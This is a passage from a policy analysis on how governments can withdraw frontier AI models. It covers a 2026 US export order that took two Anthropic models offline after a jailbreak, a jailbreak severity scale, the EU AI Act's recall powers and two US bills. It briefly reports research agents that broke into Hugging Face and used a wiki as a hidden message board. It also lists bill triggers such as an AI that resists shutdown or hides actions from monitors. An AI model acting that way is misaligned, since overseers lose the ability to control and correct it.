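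This is a strong argument for published rules. The NSA has good reason to keep some test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass them. But it could publish the pass mark in general terms, and the government could explain its decisions and let developers appeal. The Cato Institute also claims that companies which refuse voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but this is less well supported. Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test its model and had received assurances that the model was safe. That episode suggests that informal clearance offers little protection, but it doesn't suggest that the government punishes companies for refusing tests.

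A formal agency could still favour some companies. Khan notes that CAISI would develop its tests with the firms it examines and would have to hire many of its experts from them. She recommends published methods, independent checks, and leaving the final wording to the agency. Those measures would help limit industry influence but do less to stop a president from punishing a company he disliked. Anthropic's requirement that the government go to court addresses that problem more directly, though it would slow the government down.

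The Cato Institute also thinks political retaliation is especially likely against products that people use to express themselves. American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court promptly and prove that the law does not protect the film. If judges applied the same rule to AI models, a law that put the burden of proof on developers might fail, while Anthropic's draft bill would have a better chance of surviving. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The case for protection seems stronger for open-weight models, because the developer publishes the weights. A test of whether a model can attack a hospital's computers would be easier to defend than a test of the opinions it expresses.

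Like a pause, approval could protect the largest companies, since a start-up may have nothing to sell during a review. Anthropic would exempt smaller firms by covering only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But a start-up with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget could still release a dangerous open-weight model without outside examination. A threshold based on what the model can do would close that gap, and Anthropic accepts that one may eventually make sense. The government could pay for small developers' tests.

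### Models that never reach the public

Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because nearly all the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A developer can also use an unreleased model to write code or do AI research.

The proposals only partly cover models that have not been released. Anthropic's six-monthly risk reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones a company sells. OpenAI wants periodic outside assessments that include its most capable internal models, but its incident-reporting rule refers to deployed models. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model during development. Two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to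 others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It would probably not have applied to the break-in.

Drug and aircraft regulators start reviewing a product before it is ready for sale. Before a company gives an experimental drug to its first volunteers, it must send the FDA its trial plan and safety data, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. A prototype aircraft needs an experimental certificate before it can make test flights. The proposals for AI mostly copy the final approval and leave out this earlier check.

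A similar rule for AI could require developers to file a containment plan before running highly capable agents with safeguards off. The government would then have a few weeks to object. Applying the rule to every training run would slow ordinary research, so it should cover only the most dangerous tests. Examiners might also miss a flaw, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

A second check after an incident might work better. In October the NSA and two other federal bodies issued voluntary practices for AI training and testing that include confirming containment before agents resume work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. If OpenAI had needed outside clearance to restart its test in July, someone else could have asked how the agents had been communicating before they attacked Hugging Face.

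## What happened when the US government forced two AI models offline?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline three days after their release. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting foreigners use the models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone because it had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans. The department had no approval rule to enforce and did not use a recall law.

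### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

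Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and the government learned of it. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Gold, in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*, cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

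The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 stayed restricted, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because officials could check who was using it. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

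### How an export rule worked as a recall

Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the action against the two models was the first time the government was known to have used these powers against a particular frontier model.

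In his letter, Lutnick required a licence "until further notice" for any export of the two models and for any release to a foreign person, wherever that person was. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why he considered the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

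The letter's legal argument also had gaps. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from only certain countries, including Russia and China, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. It also relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

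More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not count as receiving an export at all. The user gets replies to prompts but never receives the model's parameters or code. BIS has said in the past that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Commerce Department could answer that a rival can train its own model on a large enough collection of replies, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the rules on deemed exports exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. That comparison makes the order look hard to defend, at least as it applies to foreigners living in the US.

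Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a small American company whose Canadian developers had lost access to Fable 5, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, which gave Legion most of what it wanted and left the court with less reason to rule.

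### What did the jailbreak show?

Most of the public information about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. It says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the models it listed, Kimi K2.7, comes from a Chinese company. If Anthropic is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deprive them of the ability Amazon had reported.

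Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small. Its statement on 12 June described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit code.

The government has said much less. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He was answering a question about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He would not confirm or deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. He cited no test results in the answers that S&P Global (2026) reports.

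According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for the government, since Kessler named CAISI as the office that assesses such risks. But Anthropic does not say when CAISI reached this view, and it may have been after the order.

Outside experts also disagreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said he had seen the research and that it had some valid findings but nothing unique enough to justify such a response. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said he did not see how anyone could deny that a jailbreak of a "cyber weapon" was serious.

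Stamos and Sacks can both be right, because Stamos was judging the reported jailbreak and Sacks was worried about what the model could do without its safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. A universal jailbreak, one that unlocked a wide range of harmful abilities, would therefore be dangerous, but Anthropic said nobody had found one.

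Suppose an official had put the chance that a universal jailbreak would follow at 5% before hearing from Amazon. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were to be expected, so finding one was weak evidence that a universal one was coming. If researchers would find a narrow jailbreak 95% of the time when a universal one was coming and 80% of the time when it was not, her estimate should rise only to about 6%. The speed of the discovery is better evidence. If they would find one within three days 60% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, her estimate should rise from 5% to about 14%. That is a good reason to test the safeguards again, but it is far from proof that they had failed.

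### The order compared with a car recall

The order did in hours what the car safety agency NHTSA can spend years trying to do, and it skipped nearly all the steps that make NHTSA slow.

| | A car recall that the maker opposes | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | NHTSA publishes it with its initial decision | The letter gave none, and on 12 June Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence |
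| Notice | The maker and the public can respond before the final decision | About 90 minutes to comply |
| Appeal | The government must sue and prove the defect to a judge | Anyone who objects must sue while the models stay offline |
| What ends it | The maker repairs or replaces the product | The letter set no condition |
| Products reached | Usually 60% to 75% after a year and a half | Both models, for every user, the same day |

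One argument for moving quickly is that the FAA waited for better evidence after the first 737 MAX crash, and a second aircraft crashed. Anthropic could switch its models back on at any time, so a brief suspension would have given officials a chance to learn more with limited harm. But on the first evening Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and testers could probably have settled whether that was true in a few days. If it was, the government needed another reason to keep the models offline for the rest of the 18 days, and it has not publicly given one.

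In a letter on 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked what tests supported the order and whether officials had applied the same standard to other models. They also asked whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would allow the models to return. Kessler later confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. He said no review was necessary, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on an "is informed" letter.

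The order was also broader than the evidence justified. The jailbreak got past Fable 5's safeguards, but the organisations using Mythos 5 already had some of those safeguards turned off, so the jailbreak showed nothing new about what they could do. Withdrawing Mythos 5 took a defensive tool from people who were using it to secure important systems. Fable 5 could perhaps have stayed online if all security work had been sent to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic now does with requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. An official who no longer trusted the classifiers might have rejected that option, because the classifiers would still have had to identify which requests were security work.

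Under the break-even formula, whether the suspension was worthwhile depends heavily on which danger the government had in mind. Suppose the suspension cost Anthropic and its users $500 million and would have prevented 90% of the harm from a universal jailbreak. For a $5 billion cyberattack, it would have been worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack during those 18 days was above 11%. For a $100 billion attack, the threshold falls to about 0.6%. But if the government was worried only about the ability Amazon reported, and attackers could get it from other models, the share of harm prevented was close to zero and no probability of attack would have justified the order.

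The models came back online after Anthropic trained a new classifier, which the company says blocks the reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is little help in predicting how well the safeguards would work against new ones.

Anthropic accepts that the new classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. For example, if one programming request in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier's false alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, it would stop about 100 more harmless requests for every dangerous one that users sent. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned, some users complained of restricted coding and blocked questions about basic biology. The government's action therefore continued to cause problems for users after access was restored.

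### Critics on both sides

Many supporters of AI regulation disliked how the government had done it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for regulation, said officials should not make such decisions impulsively or out of political favouritism, according to Japan Today. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, called the approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". The legal scholar Rozenshtein described the order as "a standardless export letter". Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model.

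Opponents of regulation were more divided. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thought Anthropic had invited controls by stressing the dangers of AI but still condemned the order as an escalation in political control. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "fear mongering". Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, who had both opposed AI regulation, defended the order. Dean Ball, another former Trump adviser, accused such defenders of intellectual dishonesty because they had attacked much milder measures under President Biden.

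Ball also found it baffling that the administration would relax controls on selling advanced chips to China while cutting off allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said the episode showed that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight". That risk gives other governments a reason to build their own models or buy from suppliers Washington cannot control, which would make a future American order less effective.

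Some critics suspected a political motive. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This dispute does not prove that the order was political, but the government published no reasons for the order, which made the suspicion hard to dispel.

Kessler's testimony also suggests that the voluntary testing President Trump had set up ten days before the order may be less voluntary than it sounds. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the president's executive order. His answer lends some support to the Cato Institute's prediction that firms refusing the tests will face retaliation. Bills before Congress would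 create a formal power to withdraw a model, but BIS could act on the threat Kessler described without a new law, unless a court decides that access to a model is not an export.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. In July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

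Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

The scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. The first question matters most, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak result would be rated CJS-0 today because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

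If Anthropic's account of the June jailbreak is correct, the jailbreak would also score zero under the standard the company helped write, even though its discovery took the company's product offline. A zero could still be reasonable, since a recall does little good when attackers can use something else. But comparing jailbreaks with existing tools can understate the danger. If five developers all release models that can help with a new kind of attack, a jailbreak of any one of them may score zero because attackers can turn to the other four, while the new models have made attackers more dangerous.

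The scale also rates only jailbreaks that someone has already found. The government's strongest possible argument in June was that an early narrow jailbreak made a universal one more likely, and the draft offers no way to score that added likelihood.

Later in 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses nearly the same four questions, scores each from zero to three and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called the two documents strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the second. Under the Forum's version, developers should still use their normal procedures to handle a problem that scores zero. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December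 and advises against relying on the framework before then. The framework is meant to help companies decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and the Commerce Department does not have to consult it before sending another letter.

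## Who can order a frontier model withdrawn?

The US Congress has never passed a law for taking an AI model off the market, so the Commerce Department used an export rule instead in June. Members of the House introduced two bills on 23 July that would create a specific power to order a model withdrawn, but only one of them would let officials act before anything has gone wrong. The European Union has had such a power since August 2026.

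### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts the European Commission in charge of general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers over the companies that supply them began on 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the four main articles. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it demand access to a model and evaluate it. Article 93 lets it require a company to meet a neglected duty, reduce a risk, or restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or giving misleading answers.

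The Commission does not have to take every step in turn. It can require a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Article 93 sets no such condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, only the general requirement that any measure be necessary and appropriate. It would be odd for the harshest measure to need the least evidence, and a court applying the proportionality test from the Pfizer case would probably expect an evaluation first, unless the danger was too urgent to wait for one.

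Before using Article 93, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue", in which the company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Most cases would therefore probably end in a negotiated fix, much as manufacturers start most car recalls themselves. If a case ended in a recall, the developer could carry it out from its own servers, because the AI Act defines recalling an AI system to include disabling its use.

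The Commission began using its new powers within weeks. In late August its AI Office sent formal information requests to more than 30 companies, most of which it had no informal contact with. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. It would not say when the report arrived, although the law requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

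When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. But a spokesman's warning has no legal effect, and his account of the preceding six weeks includes information requests but no formal evaluation or order.

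An EU recall also applies only in the EU, so a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack European computers. The recall would therefore do little to reduce losses from cyberattacks unless the developer withdrew the model worldwide. The Commission cannot order that, but a large developer might prefer to fix the problem everywhere rather than maintain two versions.

### The FRONTIER Act

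Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

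The bill sets no minimum probability, and its definition of "imminent" may cover harms that are years away. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A model on sale today that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents a risk today. A court could instead decide that the harm itself must be close. The sponsors could settle this by stating whether "imminent" applies to the risk or to the harm.

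Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI models, supports the bill but considers the trigger late. It wants the government to have milder tools for making companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

An order would start as provisional, and the Secretary would need only a preliminary determination to issue it. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing.

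A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one expires, with a written finding and the facts that support it. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The Secretary could therefore shut a developer down for up to 135 days on one preliminary determination and one written finding. The developer can apply to have the order lifted in the meantime, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

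At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but in federal contracting rules on suspending suppliers it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that meaning, section 8 would be a fully precautionary power, because the government could act on a well-founded suspicion.

The developer could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order expire, it seems no court would ever rule on whether it was lawful, so a suspension as short as June's could escape ordinary review. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A carmaker that refuses a recall is much better protected, because the government has to prove the defect to a judge from scratch.

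The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for assessing this kind of danger. If the department has published such methods, the Secretary must apply them before making a finding and attach the results to it, but otherwise no assessment is required. A requirement to publish methods by a fixed date would remove this incentive.

Section 8 is otherwise much more careful than the June order. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The order could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, so an official worried about hacking would not have to switch off the whole model.

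Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause covers any action that rests "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. If an official tried to avoid it by giving another reason, such as espionage, a developer could ask a court to examine whether catastrophic risk was also a substantial reason.

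### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would make companies keep the ability to stop their systems, cut off users and suspend individual accounts. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to do any of these things. The Secretary could do so only after determining that a "covered incident" *has occurred*.

Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing:

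- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires harm. The Secretary could therefore act before anyone was hurt if a system had already misbehaved in one of the other ways. But the Secretary could not act against a model that had so far behaved well, even if tests showed that it could help a novice make a pathogen.

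Some of the bill's supporters describe a broader power. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in a passage about the technical controls that the Secretary should consider requiring companies to maintain, not in the passage on orders.

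Read literally, the coverage rules would also exempt every new model. They cover only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a new model earned nothing that year. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and could fix this by counting revenue from a company's earlier models.

| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
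|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| Covered firms | Any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Firms offering others a system that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million the year before |
| Duration | 45 days, then 90 days at a time on new findings | No limit stated |
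| Proof | A preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | The Secretary's determination; no standard stated |
| Appeal | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then a federal district court once the order is final | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million a day for each violation; up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |

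Only the FRONTIER Act would let the government act before an incident, and only it would set a time limit on orders. These two features belong together because the weaker the evidence for an order, the more reason there is to make the government justify it again soon. The Kill Switch Act would require stronger evidence to issue an order but would let the order stand indefinitely, and the Secretary would not have to say what would end it. A petition would fail if the Secretary ignored it for five days.

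The daily fines might not be enough on their own to make a company comply. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so a daily fine of $10 million would be around 7% of its revenue and one of $20 million about 15%. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the FRONTIER Act's penalty for a single violation. The threat of prison or a court injunction would probably do more to make executives obey. The Attorney General could seek an injunction under either bill.

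### Where the bills stand

Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the FRONTIER Act, which went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). One sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a combined package (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting the bill and may proceed without him.

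The AI Kill Switch Act is with the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic author, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the new members arrive on 3 January, when any bill that has not passed has to start again. Broadband Breakfast reports that his party has elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, so he will be better placed to revive the bill if it fails.

Some Republicans support a kill switch for AI models. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the energy and commerce committee, wants developers to have one, though he opposes a pause on AI development because China would not stop (MeriTalk, *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*). Senator John Kennedy would leave the switch with the companies that own the models (FOX 13 Seattle, *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, 2026).

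Kennedy's position has some merit, since a developer usually understands its model better than an official does, and the June order showed how badly officials can explain their decisions. But developers can already switch off their own hosted models, so a government power to order withdrawal matters when a company thinks the danger is smaller than the government does, or would lose too much money by stopping.

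The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in both chambers in September, is more sweeping and would not depend on a finding about any particular model. It would halt work on advanced systems until a new federal department had enough staff and had written safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill sets no deadline for the department, so the length of the pause would depend partly on how fast the department could hire.

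### Could a state order a model withdrawn?

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. The law does not let an official order a model withdrawn. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

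New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 alongside the New York and California laws as state laws the bill is meant to override. That suggests SB 315 is similar in scope, but it is only weak evidence that the Illinois law includes no power to stop a model.

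The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The audit category includes any rule requiring developers to get approval before release. The list does not include emergency orders to withdraw a model, and the clause that makes section 8 the only route applies to federal officials. States could also still enforce general laws, so an attorney general might seek an injunction under consumer protection law. Trahan's outline of a revised bill would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones.

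A state can also set conditions on the AI systems it buys. On 23 September Oregon's governor ordered officials to draw up safeguards for these systems and to consider requiring a kill switch for some of them. Such a requirement would protect state services, but it could not stop anyone else from using the model.

### What can an order switch off?

A developer can stop a hosted model, one that runs on servers under its control, within minutes or hours. It could instead slow the model down, block the accounts that cause concern, switch customers back to an earlier version, or disable one ability, such as running code on other computers. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to maintain several of these options.

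A rollback to the old version of a model may prevent much more loss per dollar than a shutdown. Suppose the new version could cause a $100 billion loss, and an order would last 45 days. A shutdown would cost users $50 million a day and prevent 95% of the loss, while a rollback would cost $5 million a day and prevent 80%.

| Order | Total cost | Loss prevented | Critical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
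| Rollback | $225 million | 80% | 0.28% |
| Shutdown | $2.25 billion | 95% | 2.4% |
| Shutdown instead of a rollback | $2.025 billion more | 15 points more | 13.5% |

The last row matters most to an official. If the chance of the loss during those 45 days were 5%, a shutdown would pass the break-even test on its own, but a rollback would still be the better choice. A rollback helps only if the new version introduced the danger, so it does nothing against a jailbreak that works on both versions.

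Some effects of a hosted model also remain after it stops. An attacker still has any code the model wrote, programs that an agent installed on other computers keep running, and a rival may have trained its own model on the replies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would also cover any model developed afterwards that was trained in substantial part on the suspended model's output, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an independent rival could probably ignore it unless the Secretary issued a separate order.

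### What fails when a model stops

Many businesses now build services on someone else's model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a sudden shutdown could disrupt these services and do economic harm if officials use the power too readily. Another executive, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, thinks small companies would suffer most, because they tend to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

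A shutdown is most dangerous where the model does urgent work. If a hospital uses the model to sort incoming scans, a shutdown could delay treatment for patients unconnected with the reason for the order. Under Steel's consistency requirement, the government would have to take credible evidence of this harm as seriously as the evidence against the model. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, but only when writing the rules on shutdown controls. When issuing an order, the Secretary need only keep it "proportionate" to the incident. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act does not mention infrastructure, but it lets an order exempt particular users and set a timetable for compliance.

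Customers can reduce the harm from a withdrawal order by testing a second supplier's model in advance and keeping it ready. It seems reasonable for a regulator to require this for urgent uses. An order would then be less disruptive, and therefore easier to justify on limited evidence. A backup from the same developer would be less useful, since an order might cover both models.

### Published weights cannot be recalled

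An order against an open-weight model can stop companies from offering it as a service, but it cannot retrieve the copies that people already have. Nobody has a full list of those people, and the files work without any connection to the developer.

Each remaining copy is also a bigger problem than an unrepaired car. If mechanics repair 70% of the cars in a recall, the danger falls by roughly 70%. With a model, one person who keeps the file can share it again with everyone. Suppose 3,000 people hold copies, and each independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of posting the model again after an order. The chance that at least one of them does is

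1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

So even near-universal obedience would probably fail to make the model unavailable.

An order could still make the model harder to use. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. Many users would have to rent suitable machines, and cloud companies could refuse to run a banned model if they could recognise it. But a criminal gang or a foreign government could buy its own machines, and smaller models run on ordinary computers. The order would mostly stop law-abiding users and careless amateurs, not the people behind the worst scenarios.

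The FRONTIER Act extends an order to fine-tuned and compressed versions of a suspended model, but it does not bind a person working independently who has already downloaded the weights. The Kill Switch Act covers firms that offer a system through a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", which may not include a developer that only publishes model files.

### Deciding before publication

An order against an open-weight model is most useful before the developer publishes the weights. Suppose an order would cost $500 million, and the feared loss is $100 billion. If an order would prevent 90% of the loss before publication but only 5% afterwards, the critical probability, above which the order is worth its cost, rises from about 0.56% to 10% once the weights are published, so evidence that would have justified an earlier order could be far too weak.

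Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act could be used before a model's weights are published, because it covers release, which the bill defines to include giving other people a model to copy or modify. But the Secretary would have to know that publication was coming. The bill would require developers to publish a report on a model's abilities and risks "before or when" they release it, so the report and the weights could appear at the same time. Requiring the report, say, 30 days before release would give officials time to read it and decide whether to act. The EU is in a somewhat better position, since developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen during training.

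Developers could also offer the model as a hosted service for a few months before publishing its weights. Outside testers and ordinary users would find some of its dangers while a withdrawal could still work. The delay would have quasi-option value, as in the forest example. Hosted testing would not find everything, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. The examiners would need to try that themselves before publication.

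Delay disadvantages people who rely on open models. Researchers use published weights to study how models work, and companies value them partly because no supplier or government can switch them off. After the June order, businesses in France or Canada must see that as a considerable advantage. But attackers can also keep using a model that no government can switch off, and no recall law can be worded to remove that risk while keeping the benefit. If tests show no serious danger, it is sensible to let developers publish a model after a short notice period. If the tests are worrying or inconclusive, the case for requiring the developer to show that publication is safe is much stronger than for a hosted model, because the government cannot withdraw the weights once they are published.

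## Should frontier AI developers be liable without proof of fault?

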